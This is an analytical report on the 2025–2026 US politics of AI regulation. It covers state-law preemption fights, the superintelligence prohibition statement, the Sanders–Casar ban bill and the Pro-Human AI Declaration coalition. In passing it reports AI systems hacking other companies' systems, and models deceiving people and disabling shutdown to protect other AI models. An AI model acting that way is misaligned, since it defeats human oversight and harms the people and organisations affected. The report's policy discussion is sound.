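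Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027 and mostly requires companies to give people notice. Butler's group said the new law removed many of the original safety and testing requirements.

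Colorado's repeal of its AI law is the closest the federal campaign has come to a success, though the lawsuit may deserve only part of the credit. Colorado had amended the law before, and governors in other states had already vetoed or weakened broad rules on AI bias because they thought the rules were too hard on the industry. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's in some cases. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed its law by then.

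Minnesota resisted more. Its legislature banned "nudification" tools, which use AI to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued in July 2026, saying that it already forbade such images and that the law would punish a company for images users made without the company's knowledge or intent. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement that took no position on whether to block the law but warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The White House had said it would leave laws of this sort alone, but the department was now helping to challenge one.

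On September 4 the judge refused to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether the law was likely constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day, so Minnesota's win was also provisional.

As of late November 2026, the task force had not yet won a ruling striking down a state AI law. Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether a court would issue one before Congress wrote a statute.

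### Why each win is provisional

The ban's opponents had no common policy, so they could not stop its supporters from trying again. After losing in the budget bill, the supporters could try the defense bill and then turn to the courts and federal agencies. A law of the opponents' own, such as one guaranteeing states the right to regulate AI, would have closed off those routes, but they would have had to agree on its terms and find the votes to pass it.

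Repeated attempts to pass a ban favor its supporters, who need to win only once. If opponents have an 80 percent chance of blocking each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they will block three in a row about half the time and six in a row about a quarter of the time.

In practice, the later attempts were weaker than the first. The budget bill would have stopped enforcement in every state at once, whereas the Justice Department had to challenge laws individually. The delay also gave states time to pass more laws, and each new law has supporters who would object to losing it. The repeated attempts probably also helped keep the alliance together, since its members always had something to oppose.

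The ban's supporters have also had time to improve their offer. By June 2026 the White House and Congress were discussing a deal that would preempt some state AI laws in return for federal legislation on children's online safety, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). In 2025 Blackburn abandoned an exemption that might not have held up in court. The child-safety groups would find it much harder to reject a federal law that protected children directly. If they accepted, the unions, artists and AI safety groups would have to decide whether they could block preemption without them.

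## The call to prohibit superintelligence, and the dispute over how broad its support should be

Three months after helping to block the federal ban on state AI laws, Steve Bannon signed a call to prohibit building superintelligence. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed it too.

### One sentence with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on October 22. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. A short introduction lists dangers that include economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security threats and human extinction, and a signer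 needs to believe in only one of them.

More than 15,000 people had signed by that evening, according to the Future of Life Institute. The number later passed 50,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

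About a dozen signers gave their reasons in the launch announcement, now on the institute's site as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Bengio said that to "safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must first work out how to design AI that cannot harm people. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, "immoral" and "completely unnecessary". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads".

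Bengio and Moore can sign the same sentence because both want the work to stop now. But if scientists someday agreed that superintelligence was safe, that would remove Bengio's main objection but not Moore's. The second condition, public support, postpones their disagreement, since Moore could still try to persuade the public to refuse.

The signers disagree about whether they asked for a ban. Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The sentence allows both readings because it doesn't name anyone who would impose the prohibition.

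Max Tegmark, the institute's president, left the details out on purpose. He explained in a LessWrong post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, that experts and legislators could work out the legal wording once there was the political will for a ban. An OpenAI employee replied that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, or on how developing it differs from developing AI in general. The employee expected a prohibition to drive companies and countries to work in secret, and thought this would be terrible for safety.

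The second condition also lost the institute some support. One commenter had signed the 2023 extinction statement and would happily have signed this one if it had stopped after the first condition. They did not want a vote or a poll to settle a critical decision, and pointed out that many people had opposed the smallpox vaccine, seatbelt laws and unleaded gasoline. Another commenter replied that the condition doesn't require a referendum, only some way for humanity to have a say.

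In a poll the institute published with the Statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently counting everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including people with no opinion. The 64 percent figure is a better measure of support for the Statement's first condition.

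### The Sanders and Casar bill

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors cited recent cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into other companies' systems, and said they were holding the companies to their earlier promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

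Casar and Sanders released the bill on September 23. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

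| | Statement, October 2025 | Bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
| How long the ban lasts | Until both conditions are met | Permanently |
| Other advanced AI | No restriction | Paused until the new department has rules |
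| Penalties | None given | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Other countries | Not mentioned | The US would seek international agreements |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary that Sanders and Casar published with the bill, gives a definition of superintelligence that is much easier to meet than the Statement's. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of late 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks. Casar also said the ban covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. That spring, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, researchers at two University of California campuses had reported that seven leading models practiced deception and disabled shutdown to protect other AI models. The ban could therefore apply to AI that companies already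 sell, although Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". President Trump told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

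Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. There was no sign of a hearing or a vote by early December 2026. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### More people, or more demands

Supporters of a broad coalition don't all mean the same thing by "broad". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a wide range of people behind a single demand. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the book's website, they reject campaigning against AI in general. They argue that people who disagree about AI art, self-driving cars or military drones can all oppose human extinction, but only if nobody makes them agree on the other issues first. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each considered the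 other a terrible threat but still set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow because both feared nuclear war.

This approach gives possible allies very little to reject. The unions, churches and MAGA figures behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 took a bigger risk by agreeing on a whole set of principles.

Other advocates want to combine the demands as well as the people. One version of their argument starts from the claim that a handful of companies decide what to build and release, and answer to almost nobody. They argue that these companies harm people if today's AI is unreliable, by putting it in charge of things it can't handle, and risk everyone's lives if it is close to superintelligence. In both cases the remedies are to slow the research, reduce the hype and give the public more say, so people who worry about bias and people who worry about extinction can campaign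 together without settling which danger is greater. Coalitions with mixed motives have held back solar geoengineering and, in some regions, genetically modified crops.

The argument is convincing about who should be answerable for AI, but weaker on loss of control. A reader of Transformer described loss of control as an AI acting against its overseers, rather than as another case of concentrated power. A publicly owned laboratory with excellent labor practices could still lose control of an AI it built.

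The manager of Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York now advises Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns for AI rules. Writing as themayadecline (2026), this adviser argued in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* that AI safety is the same kind of fight against corporate power that labor and the populist left have always led. The piece argued that any rule that substantially reduces the risk of extinction will also reduce the companies' profits, so safety advocates should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to help them. It added that rules on chatbots in schools or on job losses would also cut profits and would protect society's ability to withstand a catastrophe.

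Many rules that hurt AI companies' profits do little for safety, even if every effective safety rule also hurts profits. For example, a tax on these companies might fund useful public services without affecting their most dangerous research. The appeal to resilience partly addresses this problem, but someone who expects superintelligence within two years may doubt there is time for it.

Another argument for a broad coalition is that it can give frightened people a political outlet. Police arrested a man outside OpenAI's headquarters after he allegedly tried to break in. Some opponents of AI celebrated the attack, while safety advocates condemned it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because safety advocates had raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action.

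### Objections to a big tent, and the replies

Some safety advocates worry that a broad protest would mislead people about the danger. They already struggle to explain that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human, because listeners tend to picture a better chatbot. They favor drastic policies, such as limiting how many advanced chips a private person can own or negotiating a joint halt with China. Politicians will consider these only if they understand the danger, and complaints about today's products may distract them from it.

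Supporters of a big tent reply that understanding isn't enough. Strict limits on AI would have real drawbacks, including slower medical research, and politicians who face elections need voters willing to accept them. There is some evidence that concerns about extinction and present harms don't compete in people's minds. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the US and the UK found that messages about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. This helps answer the AI ethics faction's fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, but it doesn't address the safety advocates' fear of the reverse.

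A related objection is that allies may win their demands without making anyone safer from superintelligence. Restrictions on image generators would help illustrators, but almost nobody thinks image generators could take over the world. A halt on training models larger than today's wouldn't help an illustrator whose clients already use existing models. Advocates of a pause answer that it would give every opponent of AI at least something, while hardly anyone outside AI safety would care about a measure such as a registry of advanced chips. They also doubt that safety advocates have enough influence to win alone.

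In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill that would have stopped data center construction until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. Transformer criticized the bill for not defining "safe" or addressing how to reach an international treaty, and described safety as "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. Sanders talked at length about extinction when announcing the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer questioned whether concern about extinction would survive once she succeeded Sanders as leader of the populist left.

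Transformer still said populism might be the only way for existential risk to get attention. The September bill modestly supports that view, because superintelligence was its main subject and the chair of the Progressive Caucus was a sponsor.

The September bill also shows the risk of partisan labeling. Bannon and Beck had signed the Statement, and Sanders had attended a conference on AI with Bannon the week before he released the bill. Yet both of the bill's sponsors were from the left, and Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives wanted potential Democratic presidential candidates to make the issue a top priority. A reader of Transformer warned that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration. The reader thought MAGA voters could be persuaded, but not if opposition to superintelligence looked like another left-wing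 cause.

People who fear this often cite climate change, which became a test of party identity in the United States. A commenter on Tegmark's post objected that most other countries treat climate change as a bipartisan issue and that American polarization has not really affected the outcome. That objection is more reassuring for an international campaign than for a bill that has to pass the US Congress.

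Anton Leicht made a more general case against mass campaigning in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published shortly before the Statement. Leicht argued that useful safety policies change as the technology changes, while a popular movement can't easily change its demands without its members feeling betrayed. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. More popular causes, such as hostility to big corporations, would then probably take over the movement.

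Leicht contrasted this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one ambitious goal. He thought AI safety had no goal that ambitious. The Statement soon supplied one. It avoided a number that would go out of date, but this left unclear exactly what would be forbidden. Leicht also noted that the British campaigners did not stay united on other issues, and the same could happen to people who have agreed only on a prohibition.

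Leicht also had a tactical worry. Senators had taken the calls against the ban on state AI laws seriously because they thought the anger was genuine. If safety funders paid to build a movement, opponents could dismiss even spontaneous support as manufactured, and the movement's worst mistakes would damage moderate groups with the same funders. He would rather see many narrow organizations, like the youth group Encode, that each speak for real constituents. Steinhauser's polite refusal to endorse the Sanders bill suggests that moderates can try to distance themselves from a more radical proposal without attacking it.

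Finally, some opponents of superintelligence never want anyone to build it, while others want it as soon as it is safe. Several people in the discussion of Tegmark's post thought this disagreement could wait, because both groups recommend the same thing now and a later government can lift any ban. The Statement fits that approach, but the Sanders bill's ban is permanent, so someone who hopes to "safely advance toward superintelligence" has reason to hesitate over it. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* accepts much greater differences, calling ideological discomfort "essential for a broad coalition" and noting that Alexei Navalny worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. But that example also shows why people hesitate to join such coalitions, since a partner's other aims may be worse than uncomfortable.

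### Tegmark's two camps

While many advocates were trying to bring more people in, Tegmark divided the AI safety faction into two camps. Camp A believes that someone will inevitably build superintelligence, so their own company or country should build it first, and safely, while Camp B believes that nobody should be racing to build it. Members of both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but Tegmark says that he personally invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign the 2025 Statement and that none did.

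He also thinks Camp A prefers voluntary commitments while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. This oversimplifies the split, because Anthropic, which fits his description of Camp A, circulated a draft federal law in 2026, though Mamdani's former campaign manager dismissed it as "milquetoast".

One commenter welcomed the post because it broke up a conflationary alliance, in which people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it both called their work "AI safety". The commenter thought that building it would kill everyone, and that being polite about the difference was therefore dangerous. Another commenter compared calling the case for building it "just a view" to saying that the statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer had a nuanced view.

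Others objected mainly to the title, which asked readers to pick a side. They feared that people who might have changed their minds about racing would instead defend their group. One participant thought advocates of caution would do well in a discussion but badly in a fight, because they have strong arguments and are few in number.

The division also leaves out people who support both strategies. One participant wanted both global coordination and safety work in case coordination fails. Someone at Anthropic might sign the Statement and still think the company's research is worthwhile. A commenter called this middle group "fake", claiming that most people who say they support both strategies actually help the race. Another answered that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had funded both technical safety research and work that could lead to international agreements.

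Tegmark was probably right that the shared word hid a serious disagreement from outsiders. He reports that most people he meets, including top decision-makers, think people are simply for or against AI. But people within the faction had argued about Anthropic for years and already knew they disagreed. The Statement already let them show where they stood on racing, so asking them to join a camp added little information and gave them a reason to distrust each other.

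### Whether to leave the companies

In October 2026 Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. People who accept Tegmark's division have reason to agree, because safety researchers make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit and resist regulation, and their work may make its next model easier to sell. Employees may also find it hard to speak freely. Tegmark says someone at a leading company told him they would have signed the Statement if they hadn't feared for their career. The OpenAI employee who criticized the Statement encouraged colleagues who agreed with it to sign, and did not believe they would suffer for it, but others pointed out that nobody could promise that this would stay true.

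The argument for staying at an AI company is that the race may continue anyway. The companies would then build the same systems with fewer people who worry about them, and those who left would no longer see the dangers early. One participant in the discussion of Tegmark's post made a similar argument about whole companies, writing that a "relatively responsible developer shouldn't unilaterally stop" while others carry on. Someone can hold this view and still want a treaty that stops everyone.

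Both arguments depend on how many people leave. One researcher's resignation changes little, whereas OpenAI's staff won Sam Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave together. Safety-minded staff are a much smaller group, so they would have to act together and be hard to replace. Tegmark suggested a solution to the similar problem of signing the Statement: employees could promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did too. A similar promise could work for resignations.

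Staff who leave on Bengio's advice would not slow the race if they started another competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

Cerón Uribe endorsed the Sanders bill while working at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, also spoke out without resigning. He said he was not speaking for his employer and that the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

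## The Pro-Human AI Declaration: unions, churches, progressives and MAGA figures, 2026

On March 4, 2026, the Future of Life Institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of 33 principles that it asked unions, churches, progressives and supporters of President Trump to accept. The institute had also organized the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, whose signers had to accept only one sentence. The declaration's endorsers include Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers.

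### The New Orleans meeting

Participants drafted the principles in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify them, according to Hardin (2026) in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, Nguyen (2026) reported for The Verge that about 90 people came to a Marriott hotel and didn't know who else the Future of Life Institute had invited until they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but the institute's own program dates it January 26 to 28, which is more likely to be right.

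The secrecy probably helped. No one could decline the invitation because of another guest, and participants didn't have to explain why they were meeting with one another before they had produced a document. They also agreed not to reveal who had said what.

The guest list was private too, according to Nguyen, but the program lists nearly 100 people, often with biographies. They include two staff members of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and one from the American Civil Liberties Union. Others came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, parents' groups, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the country's largest federation of unions. AI safety groups had far more people in the program than unions did. The Future of Life Institute had about a dozen, including a faith liaison and a labor outreach organizer. Studies of earlier movements found that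 such brokers help coalitions form.

The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had brought more than 100 prominent people in AI to a conference at Asilomar in California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the 23 principles that came out of it. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that leaving companies out this time was "a very deliberate design choice". At other events Javorsky had seen corporate interests take over the discussion because of their size and money. Without companies present, the group agreed quickly, but nobody there could promise that a company would follow the principles or explain what it would have to give up to do so.

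Every principle in the declaration had the approval of at least 94 percent of attendees, so in a group of 90, about five people opposed the least popular one. This is impressive for such a mixed group, but the figure covers only the final principles, and the drafters could drop or soften anything that divided people. The text in the program is almost identical to the published one, so either the earlier workshops had settled most of the wording or the institute updated the program afterward.

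The attendees voted as individuals, not on behalf of their organizations. People from the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union were on the guest list, but neither organization was among the endorsers the institute listed that spring.

### Why they joined

The institute needed allies because its main concern, existential risk, is not the public's. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank it below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, also thought that only the US government could have put meaningful limits on the AI companies, and that it was now backing them.

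Weingarten's reasons were more practical. The teachers' union already had its own "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools and could have campaigned for child safety by itself, but it could put only limited pressure on lawmakers. Weingarten expected lawmakers to be more nervous if several unions, religious organizations and some conservatives acted together. Weingarten missed the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the text.

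Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families", in a statement that Hardin quotes. Alan Minsky, who heads Progressive Democrats of America, worried about the mental health of people who live increasingly online, the unequal distribution of wealth, and a threat to humanity's existence that Minsky said no longer fazes Altman and Musk. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, compared opposing these dangers to opposing poison in the water supply, which most people would do whatever their party.

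Supporters can advertise the declaration very differently to different audiences. Ekō, a progressive campaign group, runs its own petition for it, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in which it blames billionaires like Musk and Altman and complains of rising energy and healthcare bills, which the declaration's 33 principles don't mention. The sign-up page, *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), sets a goal of one million signatures.

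### What the text leaves open

Signers say only that they "agree with the spirit" of the principles. Only the institute's name is on the preamble, which warns about an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. A union can therefore endorse the principles without accepting Toscano's view that transhumanists are in charge.

The declaration's more specific principles would require companies to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. AI could not become a legal person. Executives could face criminal penalties for prohibited systems aimed at children or for causing catastrophic harm. On superintelligence, the declaration repeats the October statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. People can accept any of these principles for different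 reasons, as in the agreements Cass Sunstein described.

The section on concentrated power is much vaguer. It opposes monopolies, exemptions from oversight, government bailouts, and any "lock-in" that would severely limit humanity's future options. Because it doesn't name a remedy for monopolies, people who want different remedies can agree that monopolies "must be avoided". An AI populist might want to break up the largest companies or have the public own some of the technology, while a conservative who distrusts government might prefer to remove rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

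| What the declaration asks for | What signers could still disagree about |
|---|---|
| No AI monopolies | Antitrust cases, public ownership, or fewer rules for small firms |
| Prosperity "shared broadly" | Taxes, wages, public shares in companies, or cheaper products |
| Independent oversight with power to prohibit | A federal agency, the states, or the president |
| Protection of children from exploitation | Whether companies must check users' ages |
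| "Democratic support" for major changes | An act of Congress, a popular vote, or an elected president's order |
| No race to superintelligence | Whether to negotiate with China or cut it off |

The right-hand column lists possible disagreements, not all of which have come up. The dispute over children came up in Florida, where a bill would have prohibited children from having accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's permission. Humans First, the group where Allen is a senior fellow, lobbied the state house speaker to allow a vote on it, according to Spitfire News. Opponents included people who object to age checks and digital IDs. They could cite the declaration's principles on privacy and liberty, while the bill's supporters could cite its principles on children.

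The declaration also omits some subjects altogether, including racial and other discrimination by AI systems, the central concern of many people in AI ethics. It doesn't mention copyright, although the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the declaration, or data centers, which have divided the labor movement. Allen told Nguyen that the group had quickly agreed that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons. The published text calls for human control in general, but the only weapons it names are weapons of mass destruction.

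A few endorsers recorded their own positions. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached a separate statement. Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, supported the declaration's "animating vision" but wrote that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work before becoming policy. Liability and competition are among the subjects on which unions, investors and small-government conservatives are most likely to disagree.

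But much of the declaration does the opposite of those agreements, with signers accepting general aims and leaving particular policies for later. Legislators who pass a vague safety law know which agency will interpret it, but the declaration gives no one that job, so each signer could keep their own interpretation until someone wrote a bill. When Sanders and Casar wrote one in September, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had endorsed the declaration, asked for something "more measured".

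### How many have signed

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had 908 individual signers and 313 organizations by late 2026, according to its website. The individual signers now include someone from the industry, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The October statement has far more signatures, over 50,000, but the organizations matter more here because a union or church can mobilize its members.

The number of organizations is a poor guide to the coalition's size. The institute's spring list includes the teachers' union, the civic group Common Cause and the consumer group Public Citizen, but also a travel website, a sports photography site, an entry that reads "Self", and a few entries that appear twice.

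The institute also overstated labor's support at first by telling The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed. It later corrected this, because the signer was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The federation represents dozens of unions with conflicting interests in AI, so its signature would have meant much more.

### The February poll

On February 19 and 20, the Future of Life Institute had 1,004 likely voters surveyed online to find out how popular its principles were. Respondents were asked to choose between two approaches to AI. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and privacy get strong protection, and companies answer for harm. In the second, AI moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Eighty percent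 chose the first and 10 percent the second, according to the institute's *New Poll* (2026). Among people who voted in 2024, 89 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 73 percent of Donald Trump voters chose the first.

Similar pairs of statements covered narrower subjects:

| Subject | Preferred more control | Preferred less control |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over AI | 77% | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 69% | 16% |
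| Children and relationships | 73% | 15% |
| Companies' responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% |

Respondents also rated individual principles. On prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has strong public support, 69 percent agreed and 9 percent disagreed.

Sampling error can't explain these results. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size, 1,004 people, would have a margin of about 3.1, and the difference is presumably due to how heavily the pollsters weighted the answers. For Trump voters alone, roughly half the sample, the margin would be nearly 7 points, far smaller than the 59-point gap between the 73 percent who chose the first approach and the 14 percent who chose the second.

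The wording is a bigger problem, because the institute wrote both sides of the argument and its own side included protecting children, privacy and families. Its opponents would have written the second statement differently. They might have offered faster cures for disease, higher wages or a lead over China, and warned that heavy rules would entrench the largest companies. The poll therefore can't show how voters would respond to a real campaign, in which each side chooses its own words.

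Each statement also combines several ideas. Someone who cares only about children and someone who cares only about monopolies would both choose the first approach, so the result can't show which idea persuaded them. The ratings of individual principles avoid this problem better, but people tend to agree with appealing statements when they give up nothing by agreeing. Nobody had to say how much economic growth they would sacrifice for an off-switch, or whether the issue would change their vote. The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranks last, which suggests that a person can sincerely support a ban on superintelligence and still care more about almost everything else.

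The poll shows that an appeal for more control over AI attracts voters of both parties when the institute words it favorably. That is useful to someone like Weingarten, who wants to reassure politicians that supporting the declaration would not offend their voters. The poll is much weaker evidence for the institute's claim of a "clear public mandate".

In February the institute also began an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which had a budget of up to $8 million and ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, the institute can't campaign for candidates. Five days after releasing the declaration, it announced that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI.

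### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had been joking since the spring about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). On September 15, 2026, the institute put Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon on the same stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people attended, according to The New York Times, as cited in Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

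The program was as broad as the declaration. Two parents described the harmful conversations their children had with chatbots before dying by suicide. The actor Ashley Judd talked about bias against women, and the institute's experts discussed automated weapons and superintelligence. Religious leaders and the economist Daron Acemoglu also came. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* before the event that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, would appear. Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown a few days earlier, and President Trump had responded on Monday by dismissing fears of extinction as "a hoax".

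Sanders spoke first. He welcomed the companies' promises to slow down but said they weren't enough, because a driver heading for a cliff has to "hit the brakes" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon then praised Sanders's summary of the risks and said they had "quite a different opinion" of the president but were trying to rise above partisanship.

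Sanders and Bannon agreed most about the companies. Sanders objected that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon accused AI executives of wanting the public to bear the risks, including the cost of future bailouts, while they kept the profits. He also said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Both positions fit the declaration's section on concentrated power.

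Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China and about who should act, the two questions the declaration leaves most open. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Trump was due to meet Xi the following week. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, giving the party no chips and no access to American technology, before turning to regulation at home.

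It would be hard to pursue a treaty and a technology embargo at once. A treaty needs China's consent, and China's leaders might take an embargo as proof that the United States meant to win the race instead of ending it. Bannon's supporters could answer that an embargo would make a pause safer, since American companies could slow down without losing their lead, and that it would give China a reason to negotiate. Some AI safety advocates want both chip controls and a treaty, so the two plans may be compatible. But the United States could impose the embargo Bannon wants without China's cooperation, which it would need for the pause Sanders wants.

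Sanders wanted Congress to act, and planned to introduce his bill with Casar the next week. Bannon thought legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", and wanted Trump to use executive power. Straight Arrow News drew a similar contrast between Casar, who would have Congress limit concentrated power and pay regulators to enforce the limits, and Bannon, who would rather have a president use concentrated power against the industry. Bannon has also backed a letter demanding mandatory tests of AI models. His preference for presidential action is in some tension with the declaration's opposition to "unilateral corporate or government decree" on AI's role in society, although he could reply that an elected president has democratic support.

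Neither route looked promising that week. The House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would make the United States lose the race with China. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that Johnson thought companies, not Congress, should police safety. Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI, wins." Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, but her party, the Democrats, was in the minority.

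Bannon kept pressing the issue after Trump took the other side, although research on the antiwar movement suggests he would have dropped it. Unlike Sanders, he had to avoid an open break with Trump. Attacking the companies and China and asking the president for help let him do that while still opposing White House policy.

### The charge of a hidden sponsor

Some writers on the right call the alliance a front for AI safety donors, and Humans First has given them the most to cite. In March 2026 the group met in a Manhattan church, with Allen representing MAGA conservatives. One organizer, Jeremy Ornstein, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Humans First "a censorship power play" while the meeting was under way. Washington Examiner's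 *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that exactly a month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" led by the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer.

The critics have a point about the group's origins. The New Orleans program lists Ornstein as working on "movement strategy" at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. Someone from an AI safety organization therefore helped start a group that soon presented itself as grassroots and conservative. This doesn't show who paid for Humans First or who chose its positions, but the quick change of identity made it easier to believe that professional organizers had picked a constituency before looking for members. Anton Leicht had warned in 2025 that opponents would use such evidence to dismiss even genuine anger about AI.

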